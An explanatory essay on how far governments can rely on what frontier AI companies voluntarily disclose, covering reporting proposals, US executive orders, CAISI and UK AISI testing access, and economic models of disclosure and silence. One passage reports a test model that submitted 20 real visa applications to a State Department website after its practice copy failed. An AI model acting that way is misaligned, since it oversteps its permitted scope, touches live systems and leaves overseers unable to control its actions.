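# Can governments rely on what AI companies choose to tell them?

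## What is reliable visibility, and how do governments learn about AI companies?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A small number of companies, most of them American, build them. Governments want to know what these models can do and how carefully the companies handle them, partly because a model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can help a thief as well as the bank. Officials get much of this information from the companies, which provide much of it voluntarily.

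Voluntary disclosure is information or access that a company gives a government without being legally required to, including under an agreement the company is free to leave. Compelled reporting is information that a company must give under a law or legal order, with a penalty for refusing or lying. The difference matters because outsiders can see little of an AI company's work for themselves.

### What the developer knows

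To train a frontier model, engineers use thousands of chips for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Nobody outside the company can watch what data goes in, how much computing power the training takes or what behaviour the engineers reward. The staff then test the model, and only they know about the tests they don't publish. They also know which failures turned up, including near misses that harmed nobody, how well the company guards the weights against theft, and how it uses its models internally. This internal deployment can begin long before a model's public release and can include models that are never released. An outsider with an account can learn a fair amount about a released model's abilities by questioning it, but very little about the rest.

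Regulators of older industries have ways to address this problem. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that aviation inspectors may examine new aircraft technology and that financial supervisors get privileged access to new products. Officials who deal with AI had nothing comparable. As an example of the consequences, the paper cites early drafts of the European Union's AI Act, which left out foundation models, the broad class that includes frontier models.

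Their paper is an early and fairly detailed statement of what developers should report, and to whom. To protect trade secrets, only governments would receive details of development: the architecture, data, computing power and training objectives of current and upcoming runs, and the uses the company expects for the model. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, reports of incidents and near misses, signs of dangerous capabilities, and descriptions of safeguards and security, including when they failed. To encourage companies to take part, Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that contribute safety information receive any. They admit that development details and safety information overlap, since a technique for making a model behave as intended is both a safeguard and part of what the model can do.

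They also set conditions for the receiving agency, which must keep secrets, understand what it reads, have the power to respond, and be independent enough to respond impartially. Independence has since become an issue in Washington. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were reporting informally to a White House office.

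Kolt and colleagues thought that developers could begin reporting voluntarily. To encourage this, they suggest masking a company's name when its reports go to competitors, and taking a deposit that the company gets back in stages as long as it participates in good faith. If lawmakers made the scheme part of regulation, they could also shield companies from liability for what they report, fund expert staff in government and punish false reports. Kolt and colleagues propose punishment only under regulation, although they list inaccurate or incomplete reporting, deliberate or not, as a danger for the whole scheme. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, so the framework partly reflects what a developer thought it could accept.

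### Promises, a duty and a revocation

The United States tried both kinds of disclosure in quick succession. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight promises by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies would test their systems before release, share information on managing risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights, and report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

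Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the July commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best. Read literally, the text exempted a new model that only matched the best of a company's rivals. The September version instead compared each company's new models with its own most advanced model. Neither version included a way to monitor what the companies did, and Wang and colleagues later found that compliance was very uneven.

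Some reporting became mandatory after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required developers of the largest models to report some facts about training, security and test results. *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Covington, traced the authority for these requirements mainly to the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on industrial supply. Congress had passed no AI reporting law to support them.

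While the order was in force, the government also signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST, the federal standards agency, announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* in August 2024 that the companies would give its new testing body, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after public release. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were memoranda of understanding without legal force. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and by November the centre was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

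Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, which ended the legal duty to report. That duty rested on an executive order, so a later president could revoke it. The voluntary commitments outlasted it because nobody withdrew them.

The US government has mostly kept to the voluntary route since. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, invites developers to let agencies examine new models for 30 days before the companies release them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier outline set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The administration wanted to see the models without having to approve them, and the final text rules out licensing.

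### Five tests

Reliable visibility means knowledge of a company's AI systems that is complete, timely, accurate, checkable and continuous enough for a government to act on. It also has to cover every company that matters. What counts as enough depends on the action. An official drafting a testing standard can work from last year's results, but one trying to stop an intrusion needs to know about it within hours.

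What governments learn from AI companies is most clearly incomplete when it comes to internal deployment. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, describes the June 2026 review as taking place before a model is released to outside partners. A model that a company keeps for its own researchers might therefore never be reviewed. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, said the plan would give Washington a closer look at that work.

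In a case involving American visa forms, a company's report reached the government late. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete applications. According to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), the model filed one application in May and 19 in August, and the company told the State Department on 8 October. The department processed none of them, and the harm was slight. But regardless of when Anthropic noticed the problem, officials learned of the May application about five months after it arrived.

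The State Department could at least compare the company's count with its own records. Governments seldom have such records, and without them they cannot judge whether a company's account is accurate. For example, Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of compliance for 11 of the 16 companies that signed the 2023 promise to protect model weights. Some of those companies may have had poor security, while others may have had good security and sensibly chosen not to describe it. Someone reading the public record cannot tell which companies are which.

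Continuity can fail even when both the company and the government receiving access want it to continue. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models that developers voluntarily share with it. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), relaying a Telegraph story, reports that at some point before October 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI before release, and then reversed itself. Britain had no legal right to the models that it could invoke against such a request.

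Voluntary agreements cover only the companies that choose to join. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short set of safety promises, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The 2024 testing agreements also left out some frontier developers. Wang and colleagues found that companies that signed the 2023 commitments early tended to score better on them, which suggests that the companies a government most needs to watch may be the slowest to volunteer.

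### From a published document to a legal duty

Governments learn about AI companies through several channels, which differ in how much choice the company has over what to disclose. Companies have the most choice with public documents. The most common is the system card, which describes a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The developer decides what goes in it and when to publish it. In a private briefing, the company tells particular officials what it would rather not publish, as Anthropic did with the State Department. Lending a model for testing goes further, because officials can judge the model for themselves. Testing before public release is called pre-deployment testing.

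A signed agreement, such as the 2024 memoranda, turns occasional favours into a standing arrangement, though either side may still be free to walk away. Voluntary codes come next, and they apply the same text to every company that joins. Wang and colleagues list Canada's code on generative AI and the code of conduct of the G7 group of rich democracies. Legal duties leave companies the least choice. The EU's AI Act imposes some, as did the 2023 American order until it was revoked. This ranking is based on how free companies are to refuse, which is a poor guide to how much a government learns. An agency that runs a borrowed model on its own machines may learn more than one that receives a short statutory form.

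"Voluntary" and "compelled" are best understood as two ends of a scale, because companies' choices are rarely free of outside pressure. When the White House announced the 2023 commitments, it said in the same document that it was developing an executive order and would pursue legislation. The commitments were to last until regulation on the same issues took effect. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) observed that the 2024 testing agreements came during a push for regulation that included a contested California bill. The timing does not prove that the companies cooperated to prevent a law. Wang and colleagues mention more innocent reasons to favor voluntary measures, such as room to experiment and a single approach across several legal systems.

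Companies also have reason to stay on good terms with officials who hold other powers over them. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests Congress consider how such steps affect industry's compliance with the voluntary order. A developer that saw this happen to a competitor may well feel almost obliged to accept the government's next invitation.

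The visa episode produced a demand that is hard to place on the scale. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, told AI companies to report incidents immediately and fix them. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the developers. The task force described reporting as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalty. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". They then held their first official meeting, where they discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They assigned Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a reporting process. A day later, NIST and two security agencies published incident practices that were expressly voluntary. A company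 that ignored the demand would risk angering the administration, but it is not clear that it would break any law.

Legal duties also leave companies room for choice. Kolt and colleagues observed that the 2023 order called for "information, reports, or records" without specifying precisely what those had to contain. Until an agency specified the details, companies could largely decide what to tell the government.

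### Telling the public and telling a government

The 2023 commitments included separate promises to publish information and to inform governments, and a company can keep one without keeping the other. Anthropic gave the State Department an account of the visa applications, but its public report the next day did not name the systems affected. The 2024 testing agreements made no provision for public transparency about the tests. Governments sometimes withhold information too. In September 2026, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

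There are decent reasons to keep these reports private. A description of how a model helped someone find a new weakness in widely used software is useful to both a security agency and a criminal, and Kolt and colleagues count the interception of such reports among the main risks of any reporting scheme. A company may also lack the authority to publish, on its own, something it has shared with a government. But independent researchers cannot contradict a claim they have never seen, so the agency has to catch any errors itself.

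When an AI company publishes information but has no separate channel to government, officials have no more access than any other reader. They can study a system card, but they have no right to the data behind it and may not see the card until the day the product goes on sale.

The 2026 accord does not clearly provide for either. As Mascellino describes them, its four layers of control are the company's own monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. A company could put all four in place without reporting anything to a government.

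## What do voluntary agreements show governments, and who can end the access?

Agreements between CAISI and the companies are the main way American officials examine new frontier models for themselves. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan.

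### What CAISI's testers receive

Under these agreements, CAISI assesses models before and after public release and does research with the developers. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased.

Developers often lend CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. The version that customers use will normally refuse to help someone break into a hospital's network, so a tester who gets only refusals cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or the safeguards are blocking it. The difference matters because users keep finding ways around safeguards, and a thief who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. Officials who test the unguarded version can measure the underlying ability, which ordinary customers cannot do.

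The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. NIST did not explain why, but this presumably lets testers use secret knowledge, such as foreign hacking methods, that they could not take into a company's office. Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

All this makes the agreements a much better source than a system card, at least on the abilities of the models CAISI receives. It is harder to tell how complete the testers' information is. The total of 40 includes evaluations before and after release, and NIST did not say how many were in each group, how long the testers had, or whether any company delayed a launch because of the testers' findings. The companies still choose which models to lend. "Frequently" also allows for cases where the testers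 got only the guarded version.

Outsiders have had trouble learning more. *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI* (Khanna, 2026) asked the Commerce Department to justify several reported decisions, including CAISI's removal of documents about the agreements. Even Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, was working from press reports.

### The June order and the August framework

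Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed a month after CAISI's announcement, set up a separate review led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which gathers signals intelligence) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency). Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has a consulting role. Only the final version of the order added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR.

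The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how the review should work. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. The developer can decline at any point.

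The order left the details to a framework that officials had to complete within 60 days. They went through it with companies in Washington on 4 August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. The White House did not publish the text, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from people briefed on those meetings, who described it to reporters for Axios' *Scoop*.

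Several features of the order and framework limit what the government will see. The first is that developers start the process. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that they may not know in advance whether a model meets a classified threshold. A company that doesn't suspect its model qualifies has little reason to ask, and officials who have never seen the model can't correct the company's mistake. One argument for keeping the threshold secret is that a developer could tune a model to do well or badly on a published test.

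It is also unclear which models the framework covers. According to Axios' sources, a covered model is closed (the company keeps the weights to itself), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it, although those systems can still be useful to criminals. The tests the order calls for measure only cyber ability, so a model whose main danger lay in biology could score below the threshold, unless officials stretch "national security risks" to include it.

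Because the order creates no licensing requirement, officials have no direct way to see the models of a developer that stays out. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden think a company that refuses could still lose out. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, they list government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources and selection as a trusted partner among the benefits it might miss. But these inducements work only on companies that want them. Even a foreign developer that wants them might refuse because, as the law firm Ropes & Gray notes, its own government could object to it giving a model to an American intelligence agency.

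The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offers a week still meets the terms. BGR reports that some industry officials had wanted a limit of 14 days. A month is probably enough for a prepared team to run standard tests of hacking ability. It is less likely to reveal problems that appear only when thousands of people connect a model to their own software and leave it running. CAISI's assessments after release can catch some of those problems, but by then people are already using the model. The Congressional Research Service lists too short a review among the scheme's possible weaknesses.

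Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Test results then apply to something close to the product that people will use. But the government sees the model late, possibly after the company's own staff have worked with it for months, and when a serious finding would disrupt a planned launch. CAISI's agreements are somewhat better in this respect, since its testers have seen models before their release.

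The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials can test these without the developer's permission. CAISI and Britain's AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in the month of its release, and Khanna cites their finding that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. But by leaving open models out, the government gives up the chance to test them before release, when a warning is most useful because nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. The administration has little hope of getting early access from a Chinese company, but it could have asked American developers of open models for it.

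The framework's security rules also involve a trade-off. The government would keep the models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them, and log access in detail. These rules make companies more willing to lend their most valuable property, and the Congressional Research Service notes that a store of model details in federal systems would attract attackers. But the rules also mean that fewer specialists can examine a model during an already short review.

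The secrecy of the framework itself has drawn the most criticism. Forlini reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* noted that neither uninvited companies nor American allies knew what the framework contained. Secrecy can also keep information from the government, because developers can't volunteer on terms they haven't seen and outside researchers can't point out gaps in a text they can't read.

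The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get the documents, as Hale (2026) reported in early September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement that month. In November, however, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

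### Pressure behind the invitation

In practice, the government has done more than issue invitations. In June 2026 it placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Forlini writes effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. Later that month, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first such request before a launch.

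OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the company did not want this arrangement to be long-term. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that, hours after OpenAI announced the restriction, Anthropic said it had the administration's approval for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely on 9 July. On 21 July, Google said it had also given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

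Some observers doubt that companies in this position consent freely. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points to the Defense Department's decision in February to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its Claude models in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. The institute says the later restriction of Fable 5 raised questions about whether that dispute had played a part. The administration's allies deny that it did.

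Pressure like this probably gets the American government more access than the order's text suggests, but it works best on models that officials already know about. The White House had previewed GPT-5.6's abilities because OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the action against Anthropic. Another developer could conclude from these events that showing officials a powerful model early makes them more likely to restrict its launch, or that surprising them would be worse. The record so far fits the second view better, since OpenAI and Google both kept sharing.

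### How Britain lost its early access

Britain's AISI has far less to press with, and in September 2026 the goodwill of developers proved insufficient.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved organisations only. The model has looser safeguards than Anthropic's public models so that vetted researchers can do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology. AISI did not get to test it before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that similar American organisations did test it early, and that Anthropic had never previously left AISI out of pre-release testing. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Publicly, the Cabinet Office stressed that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of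 its release the previous week.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, understood the request to cover the models launched that week. Reuters (2026), in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, reported that Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, and that the stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the Office of the National Cyber Director made the request and that a British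 official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

This request may explain the decision on Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic has not publicly given a reason. Politico treated the decision as a sign that Anthropic was complying, and the company's launch announcement said it was coordinating with the US government to expand access to international partners. However, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out that AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 even though only selected American organisations could otherwise use it. The senior official told Politico that US review first had been the policy for every new frontier model, yet AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release at about the time it missed Mythos 5.1. Perhaps American reviewers had already finished with Astra.

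The White House had asked for a delay, not a permanent ban. But a delay of a few weeks can amount to a refusal of pre-deployment testing, because the launch goes ahead in the meantime. Ticong notes that a later review can still uncover problems, but AISI misses the chance to test while the developer can still change the safeguards before anyone uses the model. AISI also stood to lose access to models still in development and to internal information. Anthropic had said in 2025 that government researchers received its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information.

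The Telegraph reported the administration's reversal on 11 October, in the story that The Straits Times relayed. The companies could cooperate with AISI again, but Britain still could not require them to.

AISI had other ways to study some of these models. British testers could learn a good deal by using Claude Fable 5.1 as customers, since Anthropic released it to the public and it has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1. But Fable 5.1 blocks some of the sensitive work that Mythos 5.1 allows, which is the work a security agency most wants to test. AISI could also examine Opus 5.5 and the new GPT-6 models once they were on sale, and it could download open models such as Kimi K3 without needing permission. It could work with CAISI, as it did on Kimi K3, although American officials control how much CAISI shares. The August framework left unclear whether a foreign government could qualify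 as a trusted partner.

Access as a customer was not secure either. In June, the United States imposed export controls on both Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5, and ITPro describes the controls as essentially banning foreign users from both. While they lasted, the United States could shut British testers out of even the public version.

Britain's access depended on the companies' consent, and the American government could interrupt it just by asking the companies. Any government that depends on models from another country has the same problem. Britain did not lose access for lack of money or expertise. AISI's annual budget is about eight times CAISI's, and Levi and colleagues, writing before these events, judged that Britain gave government a more institutionalised role in testing than the American framework did. A British law requiring access might have helped with products on sale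 in Britain, but it would have been harder to apply to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. It could also have left the companies with conflicting instructions from two governments.

### Who sees CAISI's findings

American testers kept their access to models throughout, but other officials restricted how the testers could use the results. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order. According to Gizmodo's summary of that story, the reason was growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

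The objections came from both parties. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help outside researchers, and cited CAISI's public work on security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Khanna complained in August that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had instructed CAISI in its AI plan to publish such evaluations where appropriate.

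The pause was partial at first, since CAISI and AISI published their preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 in July. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

When CAISI stops publishing, the White House loses no information, but Congress, state regulators, allied governments and federal agencies outside the review must rely on what the companies publish. If a developer mentions in a system card that CAISI tested its model, they have no government report to compare with the company's version. They also can't judge whether the testers asked the right questions. Withholding the details of a dangerous ability is sensible, but CAISI could do that and still publish its methods and general conclusions.

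The centre's independence is also in doubt. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

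People disagree about the informal reporting to the White House that the Associated Press described in November. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, though both views are predictions. The new arrangement may well get test results more quickly to someone with the power to act, but that person may also have political reasons to play them down.

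CAISI needs the attention and the money. It gets $10 million a year, and it has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, held the job for four days in April 2026. Chris Fall took over and resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Frequent changes of director make it harder to build the trust that voluntary access depends on.

Cairncross's office joined in asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, asked the companies to hold models back from Britain, and refused to release the framework documents. Cairncross was also one of the officials who told CAISI to stop publishing. So a few people in the White House have a large say in which governments test a model and who reads the results, and they can change their minds quickly, as they did over Britain.

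### From two companies to five

Even so, the testing agreements have lasted. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that when the Trump administration renamed the Biden-era testing body in June 2025, it told the body to pay more attention to AI's commercial potential but kept its work on evaluating systems for safety and vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the body had been expected to turn from safety to speeding up AI development, but it continued to test models. In May 2026 a spokesperson described the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic as ongoing, and the three new agreements brought the number of companies to five.

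The agreements' survival is a serious point in favour of voluntary disclosure. The federal reporting duty of October 2023 lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it, while the agreements survived the same change of president and grew. Both sides had reasons to keep them, since the government learned about new models without having to regulate them, and the companies got expert testing and a single office to deal with. OpenAI publicly called for CAISI to be strengthened in June 2026, when the White House was reining it in. The comparison is a little unfair to compelled reporting, though, because a new president would have found it much harder to remove a duty that Congress had written into law.

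CAISI renegotiated the original two agreements, but NIST did not specify in its announcement which terms are new, so an outside reader can't tell whether the testers gained or lost access. Meta and Amazon, which both signed the White House commitments in 2023, are not among the five companies.

The change of administration tested whether a new government would still want the agreements, but not what happens when a developer has a model it would prefer CAISI not to see. The developer could avoid mentioning the model without cancelling its agreement or refusing a request, and CAISI might have no reason to ask.

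## What can a government infer when a company says nothing?

Officials can treat a developer's silence as evidence when they know what it has left out, because a company with good results would probably have published them. They often know exactly what is missing, such as when a developer releases a model without publishing any safety tests, or promises to protect its weights but never describes how. They can't infer anything from silence about a model they have never heard of.

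In the early 1980s, economists concluded that under certain conditions a company gains nothing by staying silent, because everyone assumes the worst. Nearly every company then discloses what it knows, even though no law requires it. Economists call this unravelling. If this happened with AI companies, a government could rely on voluntary disclosure and would need only a law against lying.

### How silence unravels

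*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes someone selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller has counted them. The seller may put any true label on the box, or none. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven could have promised at least seven and charged more. They conclude that a box with no label is empty, because the seller would have disclosed even three apples. The seller foresees these conclusions and so does best to disclose the true number every time.

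Grossman thought it remarkable that the result doesn't depend on competition. Competing sellers with good products want to set themselves apart from those with bad ones, but the result also holds for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again and so has a strong incentive to mislead. The argument should therefore apply to a developer whose new model has no rival.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for "games of persuasion", in which an interested party tries to sway a decision by choosing which facts to report. One example is a regulated firm dealing with its regulator. In the proof, a salesman can always report everything, so any vaguer report he chooses must leave the buyer at least as optimistic as the full facts would. But a buyer who understands the salesman's motives is right on average. If vague reports made the buyer too optimistic about some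 products, they would have to make the buyer too pessimistic about others, and the salesman would have reported those in full. So the salesman can't use vague reports to fool the buyer about any product.

All this requires buyers to be able to check what the seller tells them. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A developer's score on a published test is also verifiable, at least if outsiders can run the test. But a statement that the company takes safety seriously is as vague as the doctor's claim, so readers can infer nothing from its absence.

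Disclosure must also be free, and everyone must know that the seller has the information. Milgrom admits that the second assumption is extreme, because it in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which nobody outside an AI company can do.

Finally, silence has to leave the seller worse off. In these papers, a silent seller gets a lower price, but Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that the price can stand for any action the audience takes. A company has no reason to disclose if the government would treat it the same either way. A developer that stays out of the review set up in June 2026 might miss out on government contracts and other benefits, but it faces no penalty.

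### A worked example

Suppose AI companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its score and may publish it but can't falsify it. Outsiders value a company at its published score or, if it stays silent, at the average score of all the silent companies. Each company chooses whichever option gives it the higher value.

If disclosure is free and every company is silent, outsiders value them all at the average, 50, so each company worth more than 50 gains by publishing. The companies still silent are then worth between 0 and 50, and outsiders value them at 25. Those worth more than 25 now gain by publishing, which lowers the valuation of the rest to 12.5, and so on towards zero. The process can't stop earlier, because if every company below some threshold T stayed silent, outsiders would value them at T/2, and a company just under T could nearly double its valuation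 by publishing.

Now suppose that publishing costs a company the equivalent of 10 points. Robert Verrecchia analysed this case in 1983. The cost might be the work of producing and checking the information, or the harm a company suffers when rivals learn from it. When every company is silent, outsiders again value them at 50, but only companies above 60 gain by publishing. Silence is then worth 30, so those above 40 publish, followed by those above 30 and those above 25. This time the process stops at the threshold where a company does equally well either way:

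T − 10 = T/2, so T = 20.

The silent companies score between 0 and 20, and outsiders value them at 10. A company that scores 19 stays silent, even though it is better than almost every other silent company, because paying the cost of 10 to publish would leave it with only 9. Doubling the cost doubles the score below which companies stay silent. At a cost of 50, no company publishes, so outsiders learn nothing from silence.

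Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, notes a later finding by Verrecchia that the threshold for disclosure also depends on how precise the information is. A company loses more by withholding a precise measurement than a rough one, so it will publish lower scores when measurements are precise. Tests of AI safety are still fairly rough, which makes it easier for companies to stay silent.

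The cost also gives companies a shared reason to dislike disclosure. In the example, 80 of every 100 companies pay 10 points to publish. Outsiders' valuations still average 50, so the companies are left with an average of 42 after the cost. If they had all agreed to say nothing, they would have kept an average of 50. Smith likewise concludes that a firm would prefer to commit to never disclosing, but adds that society may still benefit from disclosure.

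Silence is also harder to interpret when outsiders don't know whether a company has anything to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) explains why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firms' future earnings. Dye's explanation, which Smith and Jiang (2025) derive for their students in *Module 4*, is that some managers have no information and can't prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can pretend to be among them.

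Suppose that publishing is free again, but that only half of the companies have tested their model. The untested companies have no score to publish and can't prove that they haven't tested. They are no better or worse than the others, so their true quality averages 50. Take 100 untested companies and 100 tested ones. If the tested companies below T stay silent, there are T of them, and they average T/2. The average quality of all the silent companies is therefore

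(100 × 50 + T × T/2) / (100 + T).

A tested company exactly at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this average must equal T. This gives T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is T = 100(√2 − 1), or about 41.4.

About 41 of the 100 tested companies therefore hide their results. Outsiders value both these companies and the untested ones at 41.4, which is twice the true average of the companies hiding results but below that of the untested ones. Jiang describes outsiders in this position as giving silence some "benefit of doubt", meaning they are sceptical but not extremely so. In the example, 29% of the silent companies are hiding results, and an official can't tell which ones. Nor can an official tell whether a company that reports no incidents involving its AI agents had none or didn't look for them.

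The threshold falls as outsiders become more certain that companies have tested. It is about 24 if one company in ten is untested, and about 9 if one in a hundred is. Jiang notes that firms are more likely to release bad news as an earnings announcement approaches, when investors know that managers have probably seen the figures. Officials can apply the same reasoning to AI companies. Early in training, a developer may have no test results. Silence is a much worse sign in the week of the launch, when the developer almost certainly has some.

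The two obstacles can also occur together. If half of the 200 companies are untested and the disclosure cost is 10, tested companies that score below about 52 stay silent, so only about 48 companies publish anything.

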